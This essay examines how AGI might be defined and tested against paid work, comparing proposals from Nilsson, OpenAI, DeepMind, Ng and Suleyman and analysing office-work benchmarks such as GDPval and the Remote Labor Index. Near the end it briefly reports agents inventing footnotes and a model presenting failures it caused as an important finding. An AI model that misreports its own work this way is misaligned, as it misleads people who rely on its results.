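*Artificial symbiotic intelligence* (Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika, 2026) suggests that AGI may arrive through societies of agents that can do more together than any one model. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) treats large groups of agents as one of four possible routes to superintelligence, meaning AI more capable than large organisations of people. But those routes start from AGI, so they offer little support for the idea that narrow systems could become general by joining together.

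So far, single agents seem to account for most recent progress at the frontier. Imas and colleagues report that Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, attributes less than 10% of recent frontier breakthroughs to coordination between agents. To check whether a particular group adds anything, a tester could give the same twenty unfamiliar jobs to the whole group and to each member alone, with the same total computing power. If the group managed twelve jobs and its best member eleven, that member would be nearly as general as the group. If the best member managed only four, most of the group's breadth would come from its members working together, and the tester would have good reason to count the group as one system.

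## Proposed tests of general ability at work, and how much specialisation each allows

Published proposals for testing AI against paid work differ greatly in how easily a specialised system could pass. Some count the jobs that machines can do, some set a single job, and some leave the work unspecified. Few would set the AI twenty unfamiliar jobs.

### Counting jobs

The employment test that Nilsson proposed in 2005 requires AI programs to do the jobs that people ordinarily do. It measures progress towards human-level AI by the fraction of those jobs that the programs can do acceptably. Foresight Institute reproduces a sample of 22 jobs, from financial examiner and paralegal to dishwasher and roofer's helper. They come from a public list of more than 1,500, according to Nilsson's lecture slides, *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science* (2008). "Acceptably" presumably means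 well enough to satisfy an employer, which is a lower standard than the best workers reach.

A system that can only do office work would score low on the test. A person could do perhaps eight of the 22 sample jobs entirely at a computer, so a system that did all eight perfectly would score about 36%.

Nilsson expected colleagues to complain that the test was far too difficult, and replied that humans do all of those things. But they do them collectively. MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013), a post by a research institute that studies the risks of advanced AI, suggests giving each job its own vocational exam and concedes that this would be a bit unfair, because probably no single person could pass them all. It defends the test on the grounds that unusually talented people might pass nearly all the exams if they had a lifetime to train for each, and that a machine with general intelligence should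 be able to train much faster.

A more serious problem is that the score doesn't depend on how many machines do the jobs. A thousand programs that each do one job would score the same as one program that does all thousand. Nilsson argued for "general-purpose, educable systems" that people could teach to do any of thousands of jobs, and against automating work with special-purpose ones. But this was advice about what to build, and the score doesn't reflect it.

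In a 2008 lecture, Nilsson asked whether some combination of skills such as game playing, theorem proving and speech recognition would add up to human-level AI, and left the question open. MIRI argues that a "Kludge AI" assembled from the best narrow programs wouldn't have general intelligence, because it might be unable to apply what it had learned in one field to another. A tester who agrees with MIRI could keep Nilsson's list of jobs but count only those that one system can learn.

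### Most economically valuable work

OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". "Systems" is plural, so the definition may allow a different system for each kind of work. "Humans" could mean typical workers or the best ones, and "most" could refer to occupations, hours or wages. The definition also leaves open whether the unit of work is a task or a job, and how much training a system may have. "Highly autonomous" is clearer, and probably excludes an arrangement like Taobao's, where a person supervised every chat the AI handled.

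It is also unclear whether physical work counts. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI*, suspect that OpenAI didn't mean to include it, because the company closed its robotics division in 2021. A system that does only office work can't pass if physical work counts and makes up more than half of the total, but if physical work is excluded, it might pass by doing slightly more than half of office work.

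The word "most" allows a lot of specialisation. In an economy with 100 equally valuable occupations, a company could meet the definition with 51 separate products, even if none of them could do any part of the other 49 jobs. The definition is reasonable for someone who wants to know when AI will transform the economy, but it doesn't require any one system to be broad.

OpenAI has not kept to one wording either. Its *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans", a phrase that doesn't mention work. The heise online article *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) reports that the principles published that year by Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, put less emphasis on AGI than the Charter did.

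### Five levels of skill but only two of breadth

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind rate a system's performance separately from its breadth. A system is "Emerging" if it does about as well as an unskilled person or slightly better. It is "Competent" if it reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "Expert" at the 90th and "Virtuoso" at the 99th. A "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone.

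A tester would compare a system only with people who have the relevant skill, so its English writing would be compared with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English. A system is narrow if it does a clearly defined task or set of tasks, and general if it does a wide range of non-physical tasks and can learn new skills. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, was Superhuman but narrow. In September 2023, ChatGPT was an Emerging AGI, because it was Competent at short essays and simple coding but not at most other tasks.

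A Competent AGI has to reach the 50th percentile on most cognitive tasks. The researchers decline to set the share of tasks a system must pass, but they expect it to be very high but not 100%, because people's abilities are uneven too. They also want testers to keep adding new tasks, and would deny the label to a system that failed several tasks people can typically do.

This scheme is stricter about specialisation than the Charter because it requires a general system to be able to learn. A fixed set of products would fail, however many jobs it covered. But the scheme grades skill much better than breadth. A system that handles only billing calls and one that does forty occupations both count as narrow if neither can learn anything else, and the scheme can't record the difference between them. It also sets no standard for how quickly a general system must learn or how much help it may have.

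### A job the system hasn't seen

Ng's Turing-AGI Test checks for breadth by keeping the job secret. A judge designs a work experience lasting several days, with training followed by the work itself and regular feedback. The computer passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human. Ng keeps the job secret because companies tune their models, at least indirectly, to published test questions. He also wants to avoid rewarding tricks. In the Loebner Prize, a competition based on Alan Turing's original test of whether a machine could pass for human in conversation, some programs imitated people's typing errors, which helped them fool the judges.

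Of these proposals, this one comes closest to hiring someone and seeing how they do. But "skilled human" could mean someone experienced in the job or a skilled professional from another field. If the job is taking calls, a machine with a few days of training would have to match an experienced operator's years of practice. A professional from another field, given the same few days, would be much easier to match and a better guide to how quickly people learn.

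Passing a test on one secret job is also weak evidence that a system can do other jobs. A billing system would pass if the judge chose billing calls. Suppose judges draw jobs at random from all desk work. A system that can do half of them has an even chance of passing one test, but only about a 3% chance of passing five in a row (0.5^5). Even ten passes in a row would show, with 95% confidence, only that the system can do at least 74% of desk jobs, since 0.74^10 is about 0.05. Ng imagines a competition, which could include several jobs, but his stated pass rule requires only one.

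### Building a business, or doing a professional's daily work

Mustafa Suleyman, who now runs Microsoft AI, has proposed two very different standards. One of them, in *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million* (Suleyman, 2023), would give an AI $100,000 and tell it to make $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The AI would have to research and design products, deal with manufacturers, negotiate contracts and run marketing campaigns. A person could still approve some steps, open the bank account and sign documents. The test covers a whole business and judges the AI by the money it makes rather than by comparison with a human worker. It makes no separate provision for training.

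The work inside this one job is extremely varied, yet a system that passed the test might be unable to do any other job. If engineers trained it only for online retail, for example, it might be unable to keep a hospital's accounts. Suleyman calls a system that can pass the test "artificial capable intelligence", a stage between current AI and AGI. Morris and colleagues like the test's use of a complex task with many steps, but they consider it narrower than the Charter's definition and worry about giving an AI profit as its only aim.

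A company could also pass by luck if it ran many copies of its system. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success, 200 copies would give the company an 87% chance of at least one success. A tester should therefore require the company to report every attempt. Failure would be hard to interpret too, because most skilled people couldn't multiply their money by ten in a few months either.

His other standard, "professional-grade AGI", is closer to ordinary employment. In a February 2026 interview, summarised in Stellar Moments' *Mustafa Suleyman on Humanist Superintelligence and Microsoft AI's Self-Sufficiency Mission* (2026), he described it as a system that can do most of what a regular professional does each day. He expected it within 12 to 18 months for white-collar work, and thought models would pass the business test during 2026. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *No, you can’t make Claude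 or ChatGPT ‘suffer’* that by December he was saying models would exceed human performance by 2028 at the latest.

Suleyman's standard compares AI with a regular professional on tasks within a profession. He doesn't specify how the AI should be trained, but he expects that building one for a particular purpose will become easy. In Angelo (2026), *Microsoft AI chief gives it 18 months*, he compares creating a new model to writing a blog, and says every organisation and person will be able to have one that suits them. Separate specialised systems for accounting, law, project management and every other profession could then together meet the standard.

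Its main weakness is the phrase "most of what a professional does each day". Suppose an accountant spends nearly every day on routine entries and closes the company's books once a year. A system could do most of the accountant's daily tasks and still be unable to close the books, so the company would need to keep the accountant or at least hire one for that task each year.

### Every task or every occupation

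Forecasts also depend on whether the unit is the task or the occupation. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, according to Aguilera Briones, respondents gave a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047 that unaided machines would be able to accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. For full automation of labour, which required machines to be able to carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people, the date for a 50% chance was 2116. Both forecasts were about what machines could do, whether or not employers would use them.

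Both questions also allow no exceptions, so each date should depend on the hardest case. If machines could do every task in surgery, including planning the operation and dealing with complications, they could do everything the occupation of surgeon requires.

The 69-year gap between the dates suggests that respondents pictured different things when asked about tasks and occupations. "Task" brings to mind something short and clearly defined, such as stitching a wound, while "occupation" brings to mind a surgeon who is responsible for a patient until they go home. If so, part of the gap reflects the work that people forget when they think of a job as a list of tasks. The rest may just show that people answer questions about the distant future inconsistently.

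A survey could instead ask about AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. This milestone would cover whole occupations, as full automation of labour does, and set a very high standard of work, but it would leave out physical occupations such as surgery and plumbing.

The word "every" makes the milestone much harder to reach than the Charter's "most". If AI outdid the best professionals at everything except psychotherapy, it would miss the milestone but could have met the Charter's definition years before. *AGI*, a briefing by the AI evaluation organisation METR, sets a standard between the two, defining AGI as AI that can do nearly all non-physical work as well as an expert would, even on difficult projects that take months. This definition allows a few exceptions, and because it includes long projects, a system that can do only a job's short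 tasks would not count as able to do the job.

### Three systems under the same tests

Three hypothetical systems show how much the results of these tests differ. A billing system handles billing calls as well as a typical clerk and can't do anything else. A forty-job system does 40 desk jobs as well as a typical worker in each, but only because its engineers prepared it for all of them, and it can't learn another. A fast learner starts every desk job about as badly as an untrained person, but after a week of training it does the job as well as a typical worker, and it remembers the jobs it has learned.

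Suppose that Nilsson's list contains exactly 1,500 jobs, 500 of which are desk jobs, and that Ng's "skilled human" is a typical worker.

| Test | Billing system | Forty-job system | Fast learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nilsson's employment test | 0.07% of jobs | 2.7% of jobs | Near 0% untrained, 33% after training |
| OpenAI's Charter | Fails | Fails, since it covers too little work and only equals typical workers | Fails, since it only equals typical workers |
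| Levels of AGI | Competent, narrow | Competent, narrow | Emerging AGI untrained, probably Competent AGI after training |
| Ng's Turing-AGI Test | Passes only if the job is billing calls | Passes if the job is one of the 40 | Fails after two days of training, passes after a week |
| Suleyman's business test | Fails | Might pass if the 40 include buying, marketing and sales | Might pass if the money lasts while it learns |
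| Suleyman's professional-grade AGI | Fails | Passes in any profession among the 40 | Passes in each profession after a week |
| Every-occupation milestone (90th percentile) | Fails | Fails | Fails, since it doesn't reach the 90th percentile |

Only the fast learner could take on jobs its builders hadn't prepared it for, which was the criterion for counting as one general system. Yet without training, it would score lower on Nilsson's test than the billing system, which can do only one job. With a week's training for each job, it would score twelve times as high as the forty-job system. Unless a test specifies how much training is allowed, it can therefore rank the same two systems in either order.

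Ng's test has this problem in a milder form. It includes training, but "multi-day" could mean two days or ten, and the fast learner's result depends on which. A tester could avoid arguing about the right length by reporting how many jobs a system can do with no training, after a week of training and after three months. The forty-job system would score 40 each time. The fast learner would go from almost none to 500, if enough copies could train at once.

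The every-occupation milestone gives all three systems the same result. That is acceptable for a forecasting question, which needs a clear end point. But the milestone can't show which current system is the most general, because they would all fail until one could do almost everything extremely well.

### The claims that AGI has arrived

The best-known claim of 2026 to have reached AGI came in September, when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra. Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reports that Greg Brockman, the company's president, said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, connects the announcement to the Charter's definition, but Brockman was much vaguer. Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes him calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing"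 and, when a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Brockman also said that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract, as it had under an earlier agreement with Microsoft.

In OpenAI's examples, Astra formatted a legal contract, laid out a circuit board, filled in a draft tax return, built a 3D game and helped improve a mathematical result on the gaps between prime numbers. These examples are good evidence that one system can do many kinds of task. But the Charter requires systems to outperform people at most economically valuable work, and a tax return is a small part of a tax adviser's job. The day after the launch, Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, called Astra "Proto-AGI" because the public evidence didn't yet show that it outperformed people at most such work.

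In February, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) used a different criterion to argue that current AI has general intelligence, in the *Nature* commentary *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their conclusion that AI has it "by reasonable standards". According to the blog post *Turing cycles* (2026), their argument is that AI can do many of the clever things that people do, and that the best systems aren't confined to one kind of problem.

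The post objects that the commentary shifts from "general intelligence" to "AGI". The shift matters because a reader who hears that AGI has arrived may conclude that AI can do most people's jobs. The commentary's argument doesn't depend on that claim and wouldn't establish it. Musser reports a similar confusion, with many people now using "AGI" to mean superhuman intelligence or even consciousness.

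Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google proposes the least demanding test. He told Musser that AGI arrived with language models, because once machines had mastered language, people could ask them to do an unlimited range of things. On this view, a system can be general even if it does most of those things badly. Morris and colleagues reply that a general system must also reach a minimum level of performance. An employer would agree, because a model that attempts every office job but gets half of the invoices wrong is no use in accounts.

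Other researchers quoted in the same article set a higher standard. Joscha Bach thinks a truly intelligent system would learn better than people while reading far less. Ben Goertzel, one of the researchers who popularised the term AGI, has used Astra and says it does only what he could do himself, but faster. He also thinks it lacks a creative spark. This counts against Astra if AGI has to surpass the most capable people, but much less if the standard is a typical worker, since many employers would pay for faster work even if Goertzel could have done it himself.

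### What a system can do and what employers use it for

Aguilera Briones examined a strong version of the claim that AGI has arrived, which holds that current systems qualify because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Using evidence from 2024 and 2025, he found that the claim held only under definitions based on performance. It remained undecided under economic definitions, because these require evidence that AI is substituting for workers.

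But whether AI replaces workers depends on much more than its ability. Morris and colleagues criticise definitions based on economic value for implying that someone must deploy a system before it can count as AGI. A system might be able to do a job that the law or public opinion reserves for people. They would still count a system that could replace workers, even if nobody had used it that way. Nilsson had already made a similar change to the employment test. MIRI quotes him proposing to test whether we could automate jobs, partly because many of today's jobs will disappear anyway, as the manufacture of buggy whips did.

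The criticism is strongest against definitions that measure only economic results. METR mentions two of these, $100 billion in profits and 10% growth in world output. A company could make the profits from one narrow product. A system that could do every office job might never produce the growth if governments restricted its use. The criticism is weaker against the Charter, because a system can outperform people in a trial before any employer adopts it.

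Testers shouldn't ignore deployment altogether, though, because real use can reveal weaknesses that a test misses. Morris and colleagues rated the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert for the quality of its pictures, but thought it might be only Competent in practice, because most people couldn't write instructions that produced its best work. A tester could have a system do an auditor's work alongside the auditor for several months, with the same files, missing receipts and evasive clients, while the auditor continued to sign the reports. This would show whether the system could do the job under real conditions, without requiring a change in the law first.

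## What benchmarks of office work sample

Having an AI system work beside an auditor for months is expensive, so most evidence about AI and office work comes from benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks that testers can give to many systems. A benchmark covers a tiny part of the work it represents. Its score means little unless the reader knows which work the builders picked, what they gave the system and who judged the results.

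### Which work the builders picked

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's benchmark of office work, covers an unusually wide range of occupations. It draws on the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. From each sector it includes the occupations with the largest total wages, provided that a language model judged at least 60% of the occupation's O\*NET tasks to be digital. Workers in the resulting 44 occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, based on work they had produced. A task takes an expert seven hours on average, and a few take weeks. The main published scores come from 220 of the 1,320 tasks, five per occupation.

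GDPval leaves out physical tasks, which could make up as much as 40% of a qualifying occupation. It also leaves out work that requires personal data, an employer's own software or communication with other people. A billing call requires all three. In the nearest equivalent among the public tasks, a service representative at a government agency writes the text of one email answering a question about a savings plan.

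*APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) covers only three jobs: investment banking analyst, management consultant and corporate lawyer. Mercor, a company that runs a marketplace for expert workers, built 33 simulated workplaces for the benchmark. For each one, a team of professionals spent five to ten days acting out a client project, with some playing partners or associates and one playing the client. The teams then wrote a total of 480 tasks that use the emails, spreadsheets and reports left over from the projects. They estimated that the tasks would take them 1.8 hours on average. That may be a little high, since experts who tried 96 of the tasks took 1.4 hours on average instead of the expected 1.7.

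The experts also tried their tasks on leading models and revised the tasks to make them harder. A low score on APEX-Agents therefore shows that models have weaknesses, but not how often those weaknesses would matter in an ordinary week at a bank.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses 240 finished projects that somebody paid for, collected mostly from freelancers on Upwork. The projects took 29 hours on average, though half took less than 11.5. One client wanted a 3D model of a set of earbuds with five animations, and another wanted a new arrangement of a song for particular instruments.

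The Remote Labor Index excludes tutoring because it involves the client, project management because it involves a team, and search engine optimisation because the results take time to appear. It also includes only work that evaluators could judge by looking or listening. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) points out that this skews the index towards design, video and audio. The index provides little information about payroll or billing, even though its name suggests that it covers all remote work.

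TheAgentCompany, released in December 2024 by researchers led from Carnegie Mellon University, samples the work of one simulated firm, a small software company, instead of a whole economy. Its 175 tasks cover roles such as engineer, project manager and finance officer. At launch the best model completed 24% of the tasks. A firm is a sensible unit to sample because its roles depend on each other, but engineering is a larger share of the work at a software company than at most employers.

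In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue against choosing fields by their share of GDP or from O\*NET's list, because much ordinary work isn't worth the price of the best models. Their GDPx benchmark has 206 tasks in 11 fields, such as chip design, cybersecurity and law, and deliberately omits government and real estate. This selection suits a company deciding whether to buy an expensive model, but it is a poor test of generality because it leaves out ordinary jobs that millions of people do.

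The range of work a benchmark covers also determines how well a specialised system can score. A system that mastered one of GDPval's occupations and could do nothing else would get about 2%. On APEX-Agents, a system that did corporate law perfectly but couldn't do banking or consulting would get 33%, which is higher than any general model had scored as of February 2026.

### What the system has to work with

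A manager who asks how the company did against its plan last quarter may not mention that the plan has three versions and that the board rejected one. The employee has to find the right version or ask. In GDPval, the prompt and up to 38 attached files supply what the system needs, except for facts it can look up on the web. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that working out the context is often part of the job, and they found that models did worse when the prompt contained less of it.

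The Remote Labor Index likewise provides only a brief and the necessary files. Brand and Burnham think this is more realistic for freelancers, who usually know little about a client's business. The workplaces in APEX-Agents are messier, with an average of 166 files each, including duplicates and half-finished work on unrelated projects. But the right file is always there, and the system's instructions rule out asking for help or clarification.

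Other benchmarks include simulated people the system can ask. In TheAgentCompany, the system has to message simulated colleagues to get some of the information. ThinkingBox-Bench, described in *Mining Agent Skills from Production Traces* (2026), is closer to the billing line. It has 516 support requests from settings such as an online bank, a car insurer and a hotel booking service, and a simulated user supplies private details during the conversation. Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* describes a third arrangement, in which an agent has to carry a piece of work through customer records, inboxes and calendars, using 47 business tools.

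These benchmarks also grade record-keeping strictly. An agent on ThinkingBox-Bench fails if it makes the right decision but enters it in a nonstandard form. An employer's software might reject the same entry.

### Who judges the work

GDPval's graders are experts in the occupation being tested. They compare two or more unlabelled pieces of work, usually for over an hour, and say which they prefer. The usual score is the share of comparisons in which the AI's work beats or ties with the human expert's. Two graders agreed 71% of the time, so a single verdict depends quite a lot on the grader.

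On APEX-Agents, a language model checks each answer against one to ten criteria, and the system being tested passes only if its answer meets them all. This model matched human experts on 98.5% of individual criteria. The grading method works because most tasks have short factual answers. One task is to report a company's price-earnings ratio to two decimal places. Of the 480 tasks, 422 require only a written message.

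For the Remote Labor Index, three people decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as being at least as good as the freelancer's. They agreed 94% of the time at launch, but this is weak evidence that their judgments are reliable. Two evaluators who each approved a random 3% of the work would also agree about 94% of the time (0.97² + 0.03²), because they would both reject nearly everything. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the AI's work becomes more complex.

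Replacing human judges with an AI judge hasn't worked so far. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that an automated judge passed 17.9% of the projects by OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while people accepted 6.3%. One of GPT-5.5's projects shows how this can happen. It was asked to redesign a bathroom, and it delivered an attractive picture from an image generator and a crude, untextured 3D model. A judge has to open the 3D file to discover that the picture doesn't show the 3D model.

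### How fast the scores have moved

| Benchmark | What counts as success | Best score at launch | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Beats or ties with an expert's work | 47.6% (Claude Opus 4.1, 2025) | 74% (GPT-5.2 Pro, February 2026) |
| APEX-Agents | Meets every criterion | 24.0% (Gemini 3 Flash, January 2026) | 30% (Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026) |
| Remote Labor Index | A client would accept it | 2.5% (Manus, October 2025) | 15.8% (Claude Fable 5, July 2026) |

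Developers have published later results for the first two benchmarks, but these are hard to compare with the earlier ones. *Apodex 1.1* (2026), a developer's report from August, counts wins but not ties on GDPval. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026) warns that its APEX-Agents scores aren't directly comparable with those on the public leaderboard, which were obtained with different tools and more computing effort.

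By February, GDPval was the closest of the three to saturation. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* listed dozens of results for the new model but none for GDPval, the company's own benchmark. It reported that Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, up from 18.1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The rise was smaller on Agents' Last Exam, another broad test of work at a computer, from 53.6% to 59.3%. In November, a newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra, had the top score on GDPx.

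Scores on the Remote Labor Index have risen fastest in relative terms, though part of the rise comes from better test conditions. The first systems had an hour per project and little suitable software. By July, systems had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticised the first one's work. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, against $50 for the other two models in that round. But Opus 4.5 scored only about 4% after the testers extended the time limit and added software, so newer models probably account for much of the gain. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that another score reported for Fable 5, 16.1%, was based on 218 of the 240 projects.

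How long a task takes a person is a poor guide to how difficult it is for AI. Of the three benchmarks, APEX-Agents has the tasks that take people the least time, yet models did far better on GDPval. Within the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety found that success didn't fall as projects got longer. Current models can finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, but they struggle to transcribe music, which a skilled professional can do quickly.

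### How much of a shift is missing

Before writing the tasks for APEX-Agents, Vidgen and colleagues asked 227 financial analysts, consultants and lawyers how they spend their time. "Core activities", such as building financial models or reviewing contracts, took up 47%. The rest went on meetings (14%), emails and other communication (14%), administration (11%), learning (9%) and unproductive time (5%).

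Even the 47% includes work that the benchmark can hardly test. Consultants spend 43.5% of their time on core activities, but 10.4% of that time goes on contact with customers and 8.3% on reviewing colleagues' work and giving them feedback. That leaves about 35% of their total time. Passing every consulting task in APEX-Agents would give no evidence of how a system would handle the other two-thirds of the week. Some of that time wouldn't matter to a machine, which doesn't need to attend training days, but someone still has to meet clients and find out when they have changed their minds.

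Benchmarks also remove interruptions. The workers whom González and Mark shadowed spent about 34 minutes a day on each piece of work, on average. At that rate, a seven-hour GDPval task would take about twelve working days, and the worker would have to remember each morning where they had got to while also working on several other things.

The system also does not have to deal with the consequences of its work. In one GDPval task, the system takes the role of an account manager and prepares a quote for medical equipment. The task ends when it submits the quote. A real account manager would hear back from the client, who might want half as many devices a month earlier, and would have to honour any discount promised in the first email. If the quote contained an error, the manager might not learn of it until the invoice went out.

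Allowing an AI only one attempt can make a benchmark harder than the job. A freelancer may send a client a draft, learn that the logo should be blue and fix it. The AI gets no such feedback, and evaluators may compare its first attempt with work that the freelancer had already revised.

None of these benchmarks tests a whole shift, but a tester could build one from existing tasks. They might assign five tasks from one GDPval occupation at different times. One task would lack a document that a simulated colleague could supply, and one client would change their requirements halfway through. The next day, the system would receive a complaint about finished work. If it completed four of the tasks separately but only two in the shift, the difference would show how much testing them separately had missed. People should work the same shift for comparison, because they lose track of things too.

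### One researcher's job

Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, took a more direct approach and tried to hand over his own work. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (February 2026), he gave AI agents three tasks that people there had done, spending 30 to 60 minutes on each attempt. He then forecast when AI would do them well enough for him to use the results.

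| Task | What went wrong | Chance of success by end of 2026 | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild an interactive website for an economic model | Many of the model's predictions were wrong and some features were missing | 10% | Late 2027 |
| Write a newsletter article from supplied data | Stiff writing and errors remained after two rounds of comments | 5% | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Move a finished article from Google Docs to two websites | The footnotes were invented | 10% | Mid-2028 |

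The last task is the most revealing. Ho describes it as mostly boring grunt work that takes him about two hours, yet one agent struggled even to copy the text. Another copied it but made up the footnotes, and its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the article to more than ten thousand subscribers. A benchmark that sampled only the intellectually demanding parts of the job would have missed these failures.

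Epoch AI followed this in October with 11 tasks in five areas, including short research reports and interactive data tools, which resemble two of Ho's tasks. Mantell and Stewart (2026) write in *The Epoch Brief* that each of six models had its own workspace, a Google account and roughly the context a new employee would get, and made one attempt without human help. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. If an employee had submitted the work, Epoch AI would have rejected it or sent it back for revision.

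The models did better at coding and data analysis than at work that needed judgment. In one pilot experiment, Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was studying. A careful colleague would have caught the mistake, but a manager who read only the conclusion might have accepted the finding.

Newer models still fall short. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including the two in the title, and none met the standard for an employee. That fits the forecasts of Ho, who gave AI at most a 10% chance of completing each of his tasks by the end of the year.

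Epoch AI's researchers know a lot about AI and have exacting standards, so an ordinary office might be easier to satisfy. The trial also covers only one employer and a few tasks. Still, its judges are the people who would have to use the work. Ho warns that even success on all three of his tasks wouldn't mean AI could replace him, because he hadn't looked for the parts of his job that are hardest to automate. For example, if AI learned to write good podcast questions, the difficult part would become asking good follow-ups during the conversation.

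### From 44 occupations to 44 jobs

Suppose a system's work matches or beats experts' on tasks from all 44 of GDPval's occupations. Can it do the 44 jobs?

Critics sometimes underrate the case for saying yes. People who do the work wrote the tasks and judged the results, and one model attempted every task, so the score is not that of a narrow product. GPT-5.2 Pro won 60% of its comparisons with experts and tied 14%. Two equally good experts who tied at the same rate would each win 43%. On this kind of work, the model therefore did better than a typical expert in the profession would have.

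Most AI progress also seems to come gradually and across many tasks at once, with few sudden jumps in narrow areas. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern using more than 60,000 ratings by experienced workers on over 6,000 tasks derived from O\*NET. If so, a system that does well on a wide sample of tasks will probably do fairly well on similar ones that nobody tested. But these were text tasks chosen because a language model could attempt them, so the finding doesn't extend to meetings or unfamiliar software.

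For any single occupation, though, the sample is small. If a system succeeded at all five of an occupation's public tasks, a tester could be 95% confident only that it would succeed at 55% or more of such tasks (0.55^5 is about 0.05). If it succeeded at all 30 tasks, the figure would be 90%. Both figures hold only if the tasks are a random sample of the work, but GDPval draws only on work that experts could describe in full and hand over. Adding more tasks of the same kind would not test the rest of the work. Where tasks are strongly bundled, success at the separate tasks is also weak evidence about the whole job.

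Consistency is also a problem. On APEX-Agents, GPT-5.2 passed 40% of the tasks in at least one of eight attempts, but passed only 11% in all eight. An employer can't rely on a lawyer who sometimes reviews a contract correctly and sometimes misreads the same contract.

So the inference fails as it stands. GDPval provides good evidence that one system can produce many kinds of professional document when somebody else has worked out what is needed. At the level of tasks, that is considerable cross-job breadth, far more than a billing system has. But GDPval provides little evidence about within-job breadth, because the system never has to manage the mix of tasks that makes up a job.

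Even people impressed by the newest models distinguish between tasks and jobs. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI. He defines AGI as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer. He adds that this definition excludes most jobs, in which using a computer is only one task among many.

Success at separate tasks matters for forecasting employment even if no system can do a whole job. If AI took over all the core activities of 100 professionals like those in Mercor's survey, and checking its work took a quarter of the time it saved, about 65 people could do the checking and the remaining work. About a third of the jobs could then go without any system passing a test of a full shift, unless cheaper work led clients to ask for more of it. Brand and Burnham expect the workers who stay to spend more of their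 time planning, delegating and checking.

### What a laboratory result can establish

Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who studies how to evaluate AI agents, argued in a July keynote, published as *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026), that no milestone a company might reach in the lab will suddenly put everyone out of work. He thinks the public tends to misread rising benchmark scores as a sign that agents are about to take all the jobs, when deployment also depends on factors other than capability. He compares AI to electricity, whose effects on the economy depended on much more than the original invention.

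The evidence on missing meetings, interruptions and consequences gives some support to a stronger conclusion, that no laboratory result by itself can show that AI is able to take over a job. But slow adoption isn't evidence of inability. A factory owner in the age of steam could have learned from a demonstration that an electric motor would drive the machines, even if rebuilding the factory took another twenty years. A trial like the one alongside the auditor could likewise show that AI is able to take over an office job.

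Mazeika and colleagues reply differently, by considering the new work that people move into. When electronic calculators replaced human calculators, those workers could retrain for jobs that no calculator could do. An AI that could automate all of today's remote work without being tuned to the test would probably also have the general skills to do the new jobs. Narayanan expects jobs to change radically and people to adapt by building skills that complement AI. Whether that works depends on how quickly AI can learn those skills too.

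This reply applies to an AI that can do all remote work. Fable 5 could do about 16% of a set of projects that excludes dealing with clients, so for now the reply gives us reason to take a future milestone seriously, but not to think that we have reached one.

On a much smaller scale, a test has already led Epoch AI to partly automate basic chart-making in its daily work. Its October trial originally included this task, but the researchers removed it because Fable 5.1 produced an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time.

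## How the scoring rule changes the verdict

In Epoch AI's trial, AI could make an acceptable chart but not an acceptable research report. Most systems are similarly uneven, so anyone who wants a single verdict has to decide how to combine good results with bad ones. Two testers who combine the same results differently can therefore disagree about which system is more general.

Suppose a tester sorts all office work into ten job families, such as accounts, law and customer service. A system's score in each family is the share of jobs there that it does as well as a typical worker. System A scores 0.9 in eight families and 0.1 in the other two. System B scores 0.74 in all ten.

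| Scoring rule | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Geometric mean | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| Minimum | 0.10 | 0.74 |
| Wage-weighted mean, if A's weak families carry 5% of wages | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| Families with a score of at least 0.7 | 8 | 10 |
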